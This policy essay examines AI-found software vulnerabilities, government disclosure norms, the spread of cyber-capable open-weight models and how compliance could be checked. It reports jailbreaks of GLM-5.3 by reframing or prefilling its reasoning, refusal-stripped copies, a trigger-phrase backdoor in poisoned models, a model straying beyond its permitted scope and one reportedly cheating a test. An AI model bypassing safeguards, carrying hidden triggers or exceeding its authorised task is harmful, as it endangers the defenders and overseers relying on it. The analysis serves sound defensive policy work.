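AI has been finding real vulnerabilities for about two years. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry group of AI developers, traces the trend in *The AI Security Landscape* from one flaw in the SQLite database in 2024 to 15 zero-days that Berkeley researchers found in spring 2025 and roughly 20 that Google's Big Sleep agent found by that summer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands, and it gave the model only to selected organizations under the name Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other groups that maintain critical software, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The American process disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in a year, while these organizations reportedly found 10,000 significant ones in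 their first month of screening, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

The two numbers measure different things, because many AI findings would be useless to a spy. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, but that only three warranted their own entries in the CVE catalog, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code and thought the results were no better than those of existing tools. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that reported his view, adds that one of the model's celebrated discoveries was a known flaw already in its training data.

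By contrast, Google's threat intelligence team judged that half of the vulnerabilities AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The team thinks the difference is largely because research programs direct AI agents to audit sensitive software. That explanation is reasonable but not reassuring, because intelligence services would direct their own agents at the same software.

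The use of AI to find vulnerabilities is also spreading beyond the companies with the best models. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Finding flaws has become cheap. Nine British government departments used frontier models to check their own public code and collected 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

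Repairs have not kept up. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos found had no patch when Anthropic announced them in April. A security company's commentary in Federal News Network still put the fully patched share below 1 percent in June, though it may have repeated the April figure. *AI floods security teams with findings*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws, says that the company's customers halved the time they take to fix a critical vulnerability over the past year while their backlog of unresolved ones grew almost 29-fold. HackerOne sells help with this problem, but both figures come from its own platform. The CVE catalog shows the same pressure, with new entries rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

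A process that assembles ten agencies to discuss each flaw cannot work through thousands of them. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI requires changes to how the American government decides which ones to keep secret. Daniel knows that process from inside because he was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

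Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined about 200 zero-day exploits supplied by a private group and estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of a stock of secret vulnerabilities each year. If outsiders kept finding that share of the remaining flaws each year, they would find about 16 percent of the original stock within three years. If the rate were 20 percent, they would find about 49 percent.

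| Yearly rediscovery rate | Flaws others have found, out of 100, after one year | After three years | Time until others have found half | Time until the chance for any one flaw reaches 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6 | 16 | 11.8 years | 22 months |
| 20% | 20 | 49 | 3.1 years | under 6 months |
| 40% | 40 | 78 | 1.4 years | 2.5 months |

The case for keeping a flaw secret weakens quickly as the rediscovery rate rises. Suppose the flaw in the file-transfer program brings in intelligence worth $10 million a year, and a hostile hacker who found it would do $100 million of damage to the hospitals. At a rate of 5.7 percent, the expected damage from waiting a year is $5.7 million, so the government gains by keeping the flaw secret. At 20 percent, the expected damage is $20 million and the government loses. The break-even rate is 10 percent, or 20 percent if only half of the finders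 were hostile and the rest reported the flaw. Nobody can price intelligence this precisely, but an official who thinks a flaw is worth keeping should be able to say roughly which rate the decision assumes.

RAND's figure is probably too low for this purpose, because it counts only flaws that became public and misses any that a rival service found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris published a higher estimate in the same year. They studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including many in browsers and the Android phone system, and concluded that someone else independently discovers 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. Many people look for flaws in that software to earn rewards, so their figure may be too high for obscure products.

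Nobody appears to have published a new estimate in 2025 or 2026, a serious gap because both studies predate AI discovery. There are signs that the rate has risen. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that in October 2026, two members of a defense consortium led by OpenAI independently found the same severe vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind tens of millions of web applications. They may have been using similar models, but intelligence services have access to similar models too. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, now treats any bug that an AI tool reports as already public. He presumably expects that if one person's tool can find it, everyone's can.

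The rate at which teams find the same flaws could be lower if flaws are abundant. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and two teams each find 100 at random. They will have about 10 in common, or a tenth of each team's secret stock. If AI showed that the program contains 10,000 flaws, the same two teams would have only about one in common. The security company behind the Federal News Network commentary says it reproduced Mythos findings in several projects and then found 12 more zero-days in the same code, so Mythos had not found every flaw. But real searches aren't random. Teams search the same popular software, and models with similar training probably notice similar mistakes, which would increase the overlap.

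Before keeping a flaw secret, a government could run the best publicly available models on the same software. If any of them finds the flaw, it is no longer much of a secret and the government should report it. The government could repeat the test whenever a stronger model comes out. The British exercise suggests that the test would cost little, at least when the source code is public. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a rival might prompt the same model more skillfully or have a better one.

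### Four possible commitments

A presumption of disclosure is the easiest commitment for states to accept, since the United States already claims to follow one and Britain has published a similar procedure. In the file-transfer case, the hackers would have to show why access to the rival ministry outweighs the risk to hospitals. They might well succeed, because a presumption doesn't set how strong the reason must be.

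A time limit would give the hospitals more protection. The agencies could keep the flaw for a set period, after which they would have to report it or get a senior official to renew the exception. Software companies already use fixed periods. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives a maker 90 days, with an optional 45 more, before it publishes a flaw that its models have found. Unlike that deadline, which pushes the maker to write a patch, a limit on states would push the agencies to report the flaw.

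The right time limit depends on the rediscovery rate, or how often others find the same flaw. A government willing to accept a 10 percent chance that others know about a flaw could keep it for almost two years at RAND's estimated rate, but for less than six months if the rate were 20 percent a year. Six months is a sensible starting point. Rosen and Covino put China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so Chinese models may soon be able to find a flaw that only the newest American model can find today. In that case, the yearly American review would come too late.

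States could also promise to report flaws in critical or open-source software immediately, without weighing disclosure against intelligence interests. Norm (g), which tells states to protect their own critical infrastructure, gives some basis for this. Keeping quiet about a known flaw in hospital software is hard to reconcile with that norm. But open-source software is too broad a category, because it is part of almost everything. The Linux kernel alone runs most web servers and every Android phone, so the rule would cover much of what intelligence services attack. A narrower duty could apply to software that hospitals, water plants and power grids cannot safely run without. Even this would be disputed, because a rival's power grid may use the same control system and a state may want to exploit the flaw there.

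The fourth idea is a shared clearing house, which would collect reports, remove duplicates and pass each one to whoever can fix it. The United States began building one, called Gold Eagle, in 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it, and AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. A CISA official said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

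States would have trouble trusting an international version. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf, quoted in TechTarget, warns that a central database of unpatched flaws would attract state hackers. Some of those hackers might already work for member states. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, and China's reporting system is linked to state security, so neither government would want to put the flaws it knows about in a database the other could read. States could begin by sharing safer material, such as tested patches and warnings about flaws that attackers are already using. Norm (j) already calls for sharing remedies, so this step would need little new agreement. The secure channels that Sam Altman requested at the Security Council could carry urgent reports between governments and companies without storing them.

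### Would intelligence services lose too much?

Before AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities, usable zero-days were hard to find. Uren (2025) notes this difficulty in his review of a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, based on interviews with hackers and officials in the United States and its closest intelligence allies. The Atlantic Council wants Washington to set up a government-sponsored broker to buy more exploits, and warns that the United States may otherwise lose its remaining advantage over China. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the NSA and Cyber Command need AI tools that speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, without the usual safeguards.

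This is a good argument for keeping some flaws, but a weaker one for keeping each of them for years. An agency that uses AI to find new flaws quickly can replace the ones it reports. A disclosed flaw also remains useful, because many organizations take months to install patches. Specialists call a flaw an n-day when a patch exists but some systems still lack it. Google thinks n-days account for most of this year's growth in exploitation, and the Atlantic Council itself recommends more military research on them. A foreign ministry or hospital that patches slowly would stay open to attack.

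The loss would be real against well-defended targets that install updates immediately, such as a foreign leader's phone. Breaking into such a target usually takes several flaws used in sequence, and reporting one of them can make the rest useless. The time limit needs its renewal clause for these cases, and senior officials should have to sign each renewal themselves so that it doesn't become routine.

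### Could maintainers cope with more reports?

In the worst case, a government would comply with the norm by sending maintainers 5,000 unchecked AI findings. Volunteers would have to separate real dangers from mistakes while attackers ran the same models. Torvalds asks people who submit AI reports to check them and help fix the flaws, and the code-hosting site GitHub requires a working demonstration. A norm should set the same standard for states. Jay Gazlay, the CISA official who described Gold Eagle's preparations, also said that organizations can safely ignore most vulnerabilities, and Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of those disclosed this year. States should therefore send the most dangerous flaws first, with proof and, if possible, a patch. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also calls for public funding for open-source projects and local utilities, which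 would help them use such reports.

A separate danger is that publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it. The AI research agent Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of public disclosure and five more within seven. Events moved faster in the PHP case. The public got 18 hours' notice of a patch so that organizations could prepare. Someone then accidentally released a video of the flaw, which helped others reconstruct it, and a security company published its own fix six hours early. European government websites went offline in the meantime.

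These cases support timing disclosure carefully, but they don't support secrecy. A state that follows the norm reports a flaw privately to the maker, who decides when to publish. The patch will still reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, and AI makes that comparison quicker. But if the government had kept the PHP flaw secret, the two researchers would have found it anyway. Secrecy usually only delays the hurried patch, possibly until after a rival has used the flaw.

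### What if rivals keep theirs?

An American official could object that the United States would disclose the vulnerabilities it found while China kept the ones that Chinese companies report to the ministry. China could reply that the United States still buys zero-days and conceals how many it keeps. Neither government can count the other's stockpile, so neither could safely assume that the other was complying.

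But disclosure also weakens rivals, because a patch closes the flaw to everyone. If China already holds some of the flaws that the United States reports, American disclosures shrink China's stock. The rediscovery rate determines by how much. When the rate is very low, the two stocks barely overlap, so the United States gives up its own flaws and removes almost none of China's. A higher rate makes each report more likely to remove a flaw that other states hold, whether or not they follow the norm. The objection that disclosure is one-sided restraint is therefore strong at RAND's rate and much weaker if AI has pushed the rate to 20 percent or more. Disclosure also works less well for a country that patches slowly, since its rivals can keep using the reported flaw against it.

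### Who decides about a flaw that a company's model finds?

A vulnerability has no legal owner in the usual sense. When a company's model finds one, the person who ran the model, the developer who hosts it, the maker of the software and any government that uses the findings may all know about it. The American process covers only vulnerabilities the government holds. Anthropic or a Glasswing partner can report a flaw it finds directly to the software's maker under its own policy, without consulting ten government agencies.

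That independence is worth protecting. CISA wants AI companies to play a larger part in the CVE program, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) describes as the world's largest vulnerability disclosure scheme. Companies that find thousands of flaws could then number and publish them directly, which would help with volume. But this larger role becomes dangerous if a government asks a company to hold back a report while government hackers use the flaw. States might ask informally, and a company with large defense contracts would find it hard to refuse.

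If an intelligence service searches for vulnerabilities with a commercial model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see what it finds. The service can avoid this by running the model on its own machines. A foreign government that cannot do so would be revealing its findings to an American or Chinese company, and would be wise to assume that others know about any flaw it finds this way.

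A norm could therefore read: "States should report unpatched software vulnerabilities they hold to those who can fix them within six months, unless senior officials approve a limited extension under a published procedure. States should not prevent or delay reports by others." This wording doesn't mention AI because a government could easily claim that a person had found the flaw. Google points out that the CVE catalog also has no standard label for AI discoveries. AI is the reason the limit should be short, and it would also be used to test whether a flaw is still secret.

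In the file-transfer case, the hackers would have access to the rival ministry's files for up to six months, and the hospitals would then get their patch unless a senior official signed an extension. China could keep its 48-hour reporting rule, but its ministry could no longer penalize a company for telling the maker first. Any reported flaw that the ministry kept secret would count as one the state holds. The United States would have to include purchased flaws in its review even when the seller had demanded secrecy. Washington would be most likely to refuse this part of the promise, because some brokers would then charge more or sell elsewhere.

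## Should states have to stop cyber-capable models from spreading?

A government that keeps a software flaw secret for six months risks someone else finding it in that time. That risk grows as more people obtain models that are good at finding flaws, so some governments, companies and researchers want states to slow the spread of those models. States could probably delay the spread by a few months each time a stronger model appears, but they could not stop it for good. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and the best open-weight models now match what the best closed ones could do four to seven months earlier. It is therefore more realistic for states to promise to delay the spread than to prevent it, and poorer countries will accept a delay only if their defenders can use the models in the meantime.

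### Four duties

The proposal is spread across several texts. China wants guardrails on frontier models, Anthropic wants governments to test the most capable ones, and Rosen and Covino want laboratories to secure their weights against criminals as well as states. Combined with norms (c) and (i), these requests amount to four duties.

| Duty of the state | Closest existing norm | What it would add |
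|---|---|---|
| Require safeguards and staged release at home | (i), on malicious tools | Applies to a general-purpose model before anyone has misused it |
| Make developers secure weights against criminals and proxies | (i) | Makes a company's own security its government's responsibility |
| Refuse transfer to states or groups that misuse models | (i), including the 2025 ideas on commercial hacking tools | Extends those ideas to products that nobody sells as hacking tools |
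| Act when someone on its territory uses a model for attacks | (c), and (h) for critical infrastructure | Covers criminals who work for no government |

Suppose a ransomware gang wants to break into hospitals abroad. If it uses a closed model through an ordinary account, the developer can notice and close the account. If an insider sells the gang the model's weights, the developer's government has failed to make the developer secure them. But the gang can also download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it on rented servers in a third country. In that case nobody has stolen the weights or transferred them to the gang in particular. Before publication, only staged release could have helped. Once the weights are public, the only state that can help is the one where the servers are.

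The duty to refuse transfers is incompatible with open release, because publishing a model makes it available to everyone, including the groups a state has promised to refuse. States would have to either forbid the publication of highly cyber-capable models or exempt published weights, and an exemption would still let those groups obtain the models.

The duty on hosting is easier to accept. Norm (c) concerns internationally wrongful acts, which a gang working for itself does not normally commit, so the new duty would cover cases that norm (c) misses. It should apply only when a state receives a credible report, because norm (c) doesn't require governments to monitor their networks either. It should also cover only running a model for an attack, not storing one, because otherwise it would extend to every site that offers models for download.

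Requiring states to secure model weights against criminals would place little burden on strong states, which would remain free to steal each other's weights. But it wouldn't stop distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this passes on the capability without the safeguards.

### How quickly open models catch up

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5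 was the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations.

About three months later, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished the range, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. The range has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so a success means that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

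AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated the lag more systematically. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and CAISI (2026) independently placed it at a similar level. On the longer attack ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

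Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to repeating them in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic ran these tests and sells closed models, but the American institute also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly larger gap. Both estimates are consistent with the earlier range of four to seven months.

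Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a much better protected simulated network, in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. The median run with the newer model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the result doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-run company. But if open-weight models stay less than seven months behind closed ones, one should be able to do the same by the middle of 2027.

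### What four to seven months buys

Defenders with early access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone else has comparable tools. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) credit the head start from Project Glasswing with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Most of those were reportedly found in the first month, so the total is little help in judging the value of the other four months, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

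The benefit depends on how long software makers take to write a patch and users take to install it. Suppose defenders get a new closed model on day 0 and an equally capable open-weight model arrives 120 or 210 days later. The table gives the last day defenders can find a flaw and still have the patch installed before the open-weight model arrives.

| Time to write the patch + time to install it | Open model after 120 days | Open model after 210 days |
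|---|---|---|
| 90 days + 30 days | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| 30 days + 30 days | Day 60 | Day 150 |
| 30 days + 7 days | Day 83 | Day 173 |

If software makers take the full 90 days that Anthropic normally allows them to fix a flaw, and users take another month to install the fix, a four-month lag protects almost nobody. A seven-month lag protects against flaws that defenders find in the first three months. Patching 60 days faster helps as much as delaying the open model by 60 days, and it requires no foreign government's agreement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor.

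The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that an open model's arrival exposes every flaw at once. Attackers still have to find each one, and Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts suggests that the ability arrives gradually. But the calculation also assumes, too optimistically, that attackers cannot use the closed model. A stolen account or a way around its safeguards would shorten the head start.

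Still, an extra three months could make a nearly useless head start useful, so it is reasonable for states to want that from a norm.

### Wassenaar, Pall Mall and China's draft ban

States have tried to control hacking tools before, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its roughly forty members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), and each member controls their export under its own law. In December 2013 the members added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", meaning code that gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or change how a program runs. They left the code itself off the list but included technology for developing it, a category broad enough to cover a researcher's explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

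When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers protested that they might need a license to tell a foreign company about a vulnerability in that company's product. The US government shelved the proposal and reopened the negotiations. In December 2017 the members exempted exchanges for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and the department issued its rules in October 2021.

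Those eight years are a poor precedent for models that are out of date within a year. States could avoid repeating the mistake by writing the exemption for defenders into an AI norm from the start. Membership is a harder problem, because China has never joined the arrangement and developers there publish most of the leading open-weight models. The arrangement also does not control software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, so open weights would presumably be exempt. US export rules issued in January 2025 likewise exempted published weights and controlled only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The next administration dropped the rules that May.

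The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in London in February 2024, deals with companies that sell spyware and other intrusion tools. Companies and civil society take part alongside governments. In April 2025 the process produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than twenty have endorsed. Those states pledge to regulate vendors, control exports and supervise their own use of the tools. Israel, where the maker of the Pegasus spyware is based, did not sign the founding declaration.

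Pall Mall's strongest tool is government purchasing. Spyware companies depend on governments as customers, so a group of governments that refuses to buy from irresponsible vendors can hurt their business. Governments also buy access to closed AI models and could attach conditions in the same way. They have no such influence over a developer that gives its weights away, and a gang that attacks hospitals with the model doesn't need to buy it from anyone. Pakistan's delegate described a similar difficulty in the July debate at the Global Mechanism, saying that states had turned commercial hardware, cloud services and software to military and intelligence use, which made non-proliferation "exceptionally challenging", according to the United Nations transcript.

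The closest thing to a non-proliferation rule for AI is a draft Chinese export ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce published the draft in October 2026. It would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. It could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that the government considers "world-leading".

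That last provision may have more than one motive. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. An export ban would also leave Chinese hackers free to use the models at home, so it would do more to preserve China's advantage than to prevent attacks from its territory. Even so, the draft would apply before a model spreads, and it comes from the government with the most influence over open-weight developers. A UN norm would have a better chance if it built on China's own draft.

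### What the laboratories already hold back

Developers began limiting access before any norm required it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, like Glasswing, favors network defenders.

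Z.ai tried a weaker version that suits open weights. On 14 August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Ding and Anderson report that the company also warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Two weeks is a small fraction of the time that makers and users normally need to fix flaws, but the delay is a precedent that an open-weight developer set voluntarily.

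The controls that Z.ai built into the model were less useful. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. It complied 64 percent of the time when the researchers called the same request an authorized security exercise, and 92 percent of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. A copy with its refusals removed always complied. Kumari reports that several developers published modified copies within days of the launch. Even without these techniques, the security company Irregular met no refusals in 13 simulated attacks, three of which GLM-5.3 completed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A rule that requires refusals in open-weight models would therefore be nearly useless. For those models, what matters is when developers release the weights and what the model can do at that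 point.

Some Chinese companies have started to restrict their models. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the draft export ban, although Tencent's chief AI scientist also spoke of a threshold beyond which models can do real harm. If companies could remove a model's offensive skills and keep its defensive ones, much of the dispute over open weights would go away. It is uncertain whether they can, because finding a flaw to fix it is also much of the work of attacking it, and others can retrain an open model to restore what its developer removed.

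Limits on closed models may also slow imitation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on hacking, and US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi is weaker at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on its outputs would rarely see answers to them. This explanation fits the Kimi results, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview a month later. Withholding those answers may have delayed competitors, though evidently not by much.

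Governments have asked AI companies for different things. The United States has relied on voluntary testing, and Rosen and Covino complain that the agreements seem to cover only models intended for public release, which would leave out a laboratory's strongest internal models. China criticized Anthropic's choice of testers in May and drafted its own restrictions in October. No government appears to have asked a developer to give other countries' defenders early access, which is what those countries need most.

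### Who loses when weights stay private

Many developing states fear that a non-proliferation norm would exclude them. In July, Thailand made it a condition that new norms not shut poorer states out of technology. According to the United Nations transcript, Nicaragua complained in the threats debate that sanctions already limit its access to software and digital services, making critical infrastructure harder to protect. Such governments would see an export rule for AI models as another restriction on their access to technology. Until this autumn, they could count on Chinese companies to publish strong models. If Beijing adopts its draft, both leading AI powers will be keeping their best models from them.

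Defenders have good reasons to prefer open-weight models. They can use them without disclosing the details of their weaknesses to a foreign company, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risk and uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, The Decoder reports.

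Price matters too. The Israeli company A Security had several models search for planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has open weights, found 93 percent of them at $0.81 each, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan, and GLM-5.3 was no cheaper than the cheapest closed model. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task more often than the others, which is a problem for defenders who have permission to test only certain systems. Still, a tenfold price difference would matter to a city hospital with a small budget.

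Criminals use open models too. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. A country that relies on cheap open models for its defense is also likely to have many hospitals and water utilities that patch slowly, which a gang with the same model would target. Meserole expects small, poorly funded operators to suffer most, because attacks that once weren't worth a skilled hacker's time are becoming cheap to automate. Free release is therefore both the best source of tools for the poorest states and a serious danger to them, and they shouldn't have to choose between tools and safety.

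### A delay in exchange for access

States could offer them a temporary delay in the release of a model's weights, with access to the model in the meantime. Developers would give vetted defenders a new model first and publish the weights later. The natural recipients are the national emergency response teams that norm (k) already protects, because every government can name its own. Adding a 90-day delay to a four-month lag would give defenders about seven months, which falls in the more useful column of the table above.

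Access to the models need not cost much. Repeating the £13,000 British code check in 100 countries would cost about £1.3 million in model use, probably less than one laboratory spends on a minor product launch. Staff who can judge and fix the results would cost far more. Without training, an access program would mostly produce lists of flaws that nobody has time to fix. Similarly, Rosen and Covino think Glasswing gives defenders an advantage only if they learn about the flaws in time to patch them.

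A poorer state could still object, correctly, that a foreign company can end its access at any moment and may see every weakness the state's response team finds. Publishing the weights after 90 days answers the first objection for open models, since the team can then keep its own copy. The second objection is harder to answer for closed models. A developer could promise not to read or store the team's work, but would then have more trouble noticing if a team member used the model for attacks.

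The rule also needs a threshold for "highly cyber-capable". Any fixed score would soon cover ordinary models, as the 32-step range shows. A better test is whether a model is clearly stronger at hacking than every open-weight model already available. Delaying a weaker one protects nobody. The threshold would then rise without new negotiations, and most developers, including nearly all small ones and universities, would never reach it. The wording could be:

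States should ensure that a developer gives defenders, including other states' emergency response teams, at least 90 days to use an AI model before publishing its weights if the model is clearly more capable of cyber attacks than any already public. States that learn someone is using an AI model on their territory to attack another state should take reasonable steps to stop them.

This norm is fragile because one careless developer could end the delay for everyone. But few governments would have to act. The open-weight models that AISI and its American counterpart singled out for testing this summer all came from China, so Beijing's compliance would be enough to get most of the effect for now. In return, American companies would have to do more than they do today by opening programs like Glasswing to response teams abroad.

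China might accept a delay, since it has drafted something stricter and its own networks are exposed to whatever its companies publish. It would also want Chinese defenders to have access to American models, the subject of Wang's complaint in May. Washington is unlikely to agree, because American officials would expect whatever a Chinese response team found to reach bodies tied to state security, as the flaws that Chinese companies report already do. They would probably admit Thailand's team to the program but not China's, so Beijing would be holding back its own companies' models and getting little in return.

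## Could anyone check that states kept such promises?

China could show that it was holding back its companies' models, because anyone can check whether a model's weights are available for download. The other promises are harder to check. If a government planted a flaw in a public model, or let an agent erase a port's database without human approval, outsiders might notice the result but would struggle to prove who was responsible. If it kept a vulnerability secret for longer than six months, outsiders would probably never find out. Some methods can make lying riskier, but none would let outsiders confirm that a state is keeping its word, which inspectors often can do with missiles.

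### Why inspectors can't count code

Inspectors under existing arms treaties locate and count weapons, measure their properties and trace their sale, as Reinhold and Reuter explain in *Verification in Cyberspace* (2024). For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, experts developed a detector that told missile types apart by their neutron signatures, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

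Unlike a nuclear warhead, attack code emits no radiation that inspectors could detect. A government can copy it to any computer or hide it in an encrypted area that looks like free disk space. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, add that a state can recreate a tool it claims to have destroyed. They also doubt that counting tools would mean much, because some work against only one target.

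Finding attack tools would not prove to an inspector that a state had broken its promise, because security teams use the same programs as intruders to test their own networks. Reinhold and Reuter point out that most attacks, including those that investigators attribute to states, rely on off-the-shelf software. AI models that find software flaws raise the same problem.

Inspection would also harm the state being inspected. Borghard and Lonergan argue that because people can write malicious code almost anywhere, a government would have to open all its networks to foreign inspectors, who would learn where those networks are weak. Unlike a missile, which still works after inspection, a zero-day becomes useless once the inspector's government warns the software's maker.

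During the Cold War, states avoided some of these difficulties by watching each other from space. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). In cyberspace, a state would have to break into its rival's networks to see anything comparable. Borghard and Lonergan warn that a government that discovers the intruder can't tell a compliance check from preparation for an attack, and might retaliate.

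Finally, a government can't show visitors the attacks it decided against, as it can an emergency response team it has set up. Helene Pleil, co-author of the interview study *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023), reports that experts see no chance for verification because it would be too intrusive. According to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, she concludes that states should ban certain actions instead of tools. The four draft norms mostly do that already, so checking compliance depends on the evidence each forbidden act leaves.

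### What a breach of each norm would leave behind

Disruption is the easiest act against AI companies to detect. Bank customers noticed when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers, and they would notice an outage if a cyberattack shut down the same buildings, although the operator would have to rule out an ordinary fault before calling it an attack. If a thief copies model weights, the only trace may be an unusually large transfer in the laboratory's network records, and a company that finds this evidence has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

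The draft norm against hidden functions in public AI models has an advantage here because some of the evidence is public. Anyone can download a poisoned dataset, and often the model trained on it too. But a model that writes flawed login code only after it sees a certain phrase will pass every test that omits the phrase. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues more generally that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, no measurement that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. Even if someone finds the doctored samples, they may look like a careless programmer's mistakes, and the account that uploaded them may not be traceable to a government.

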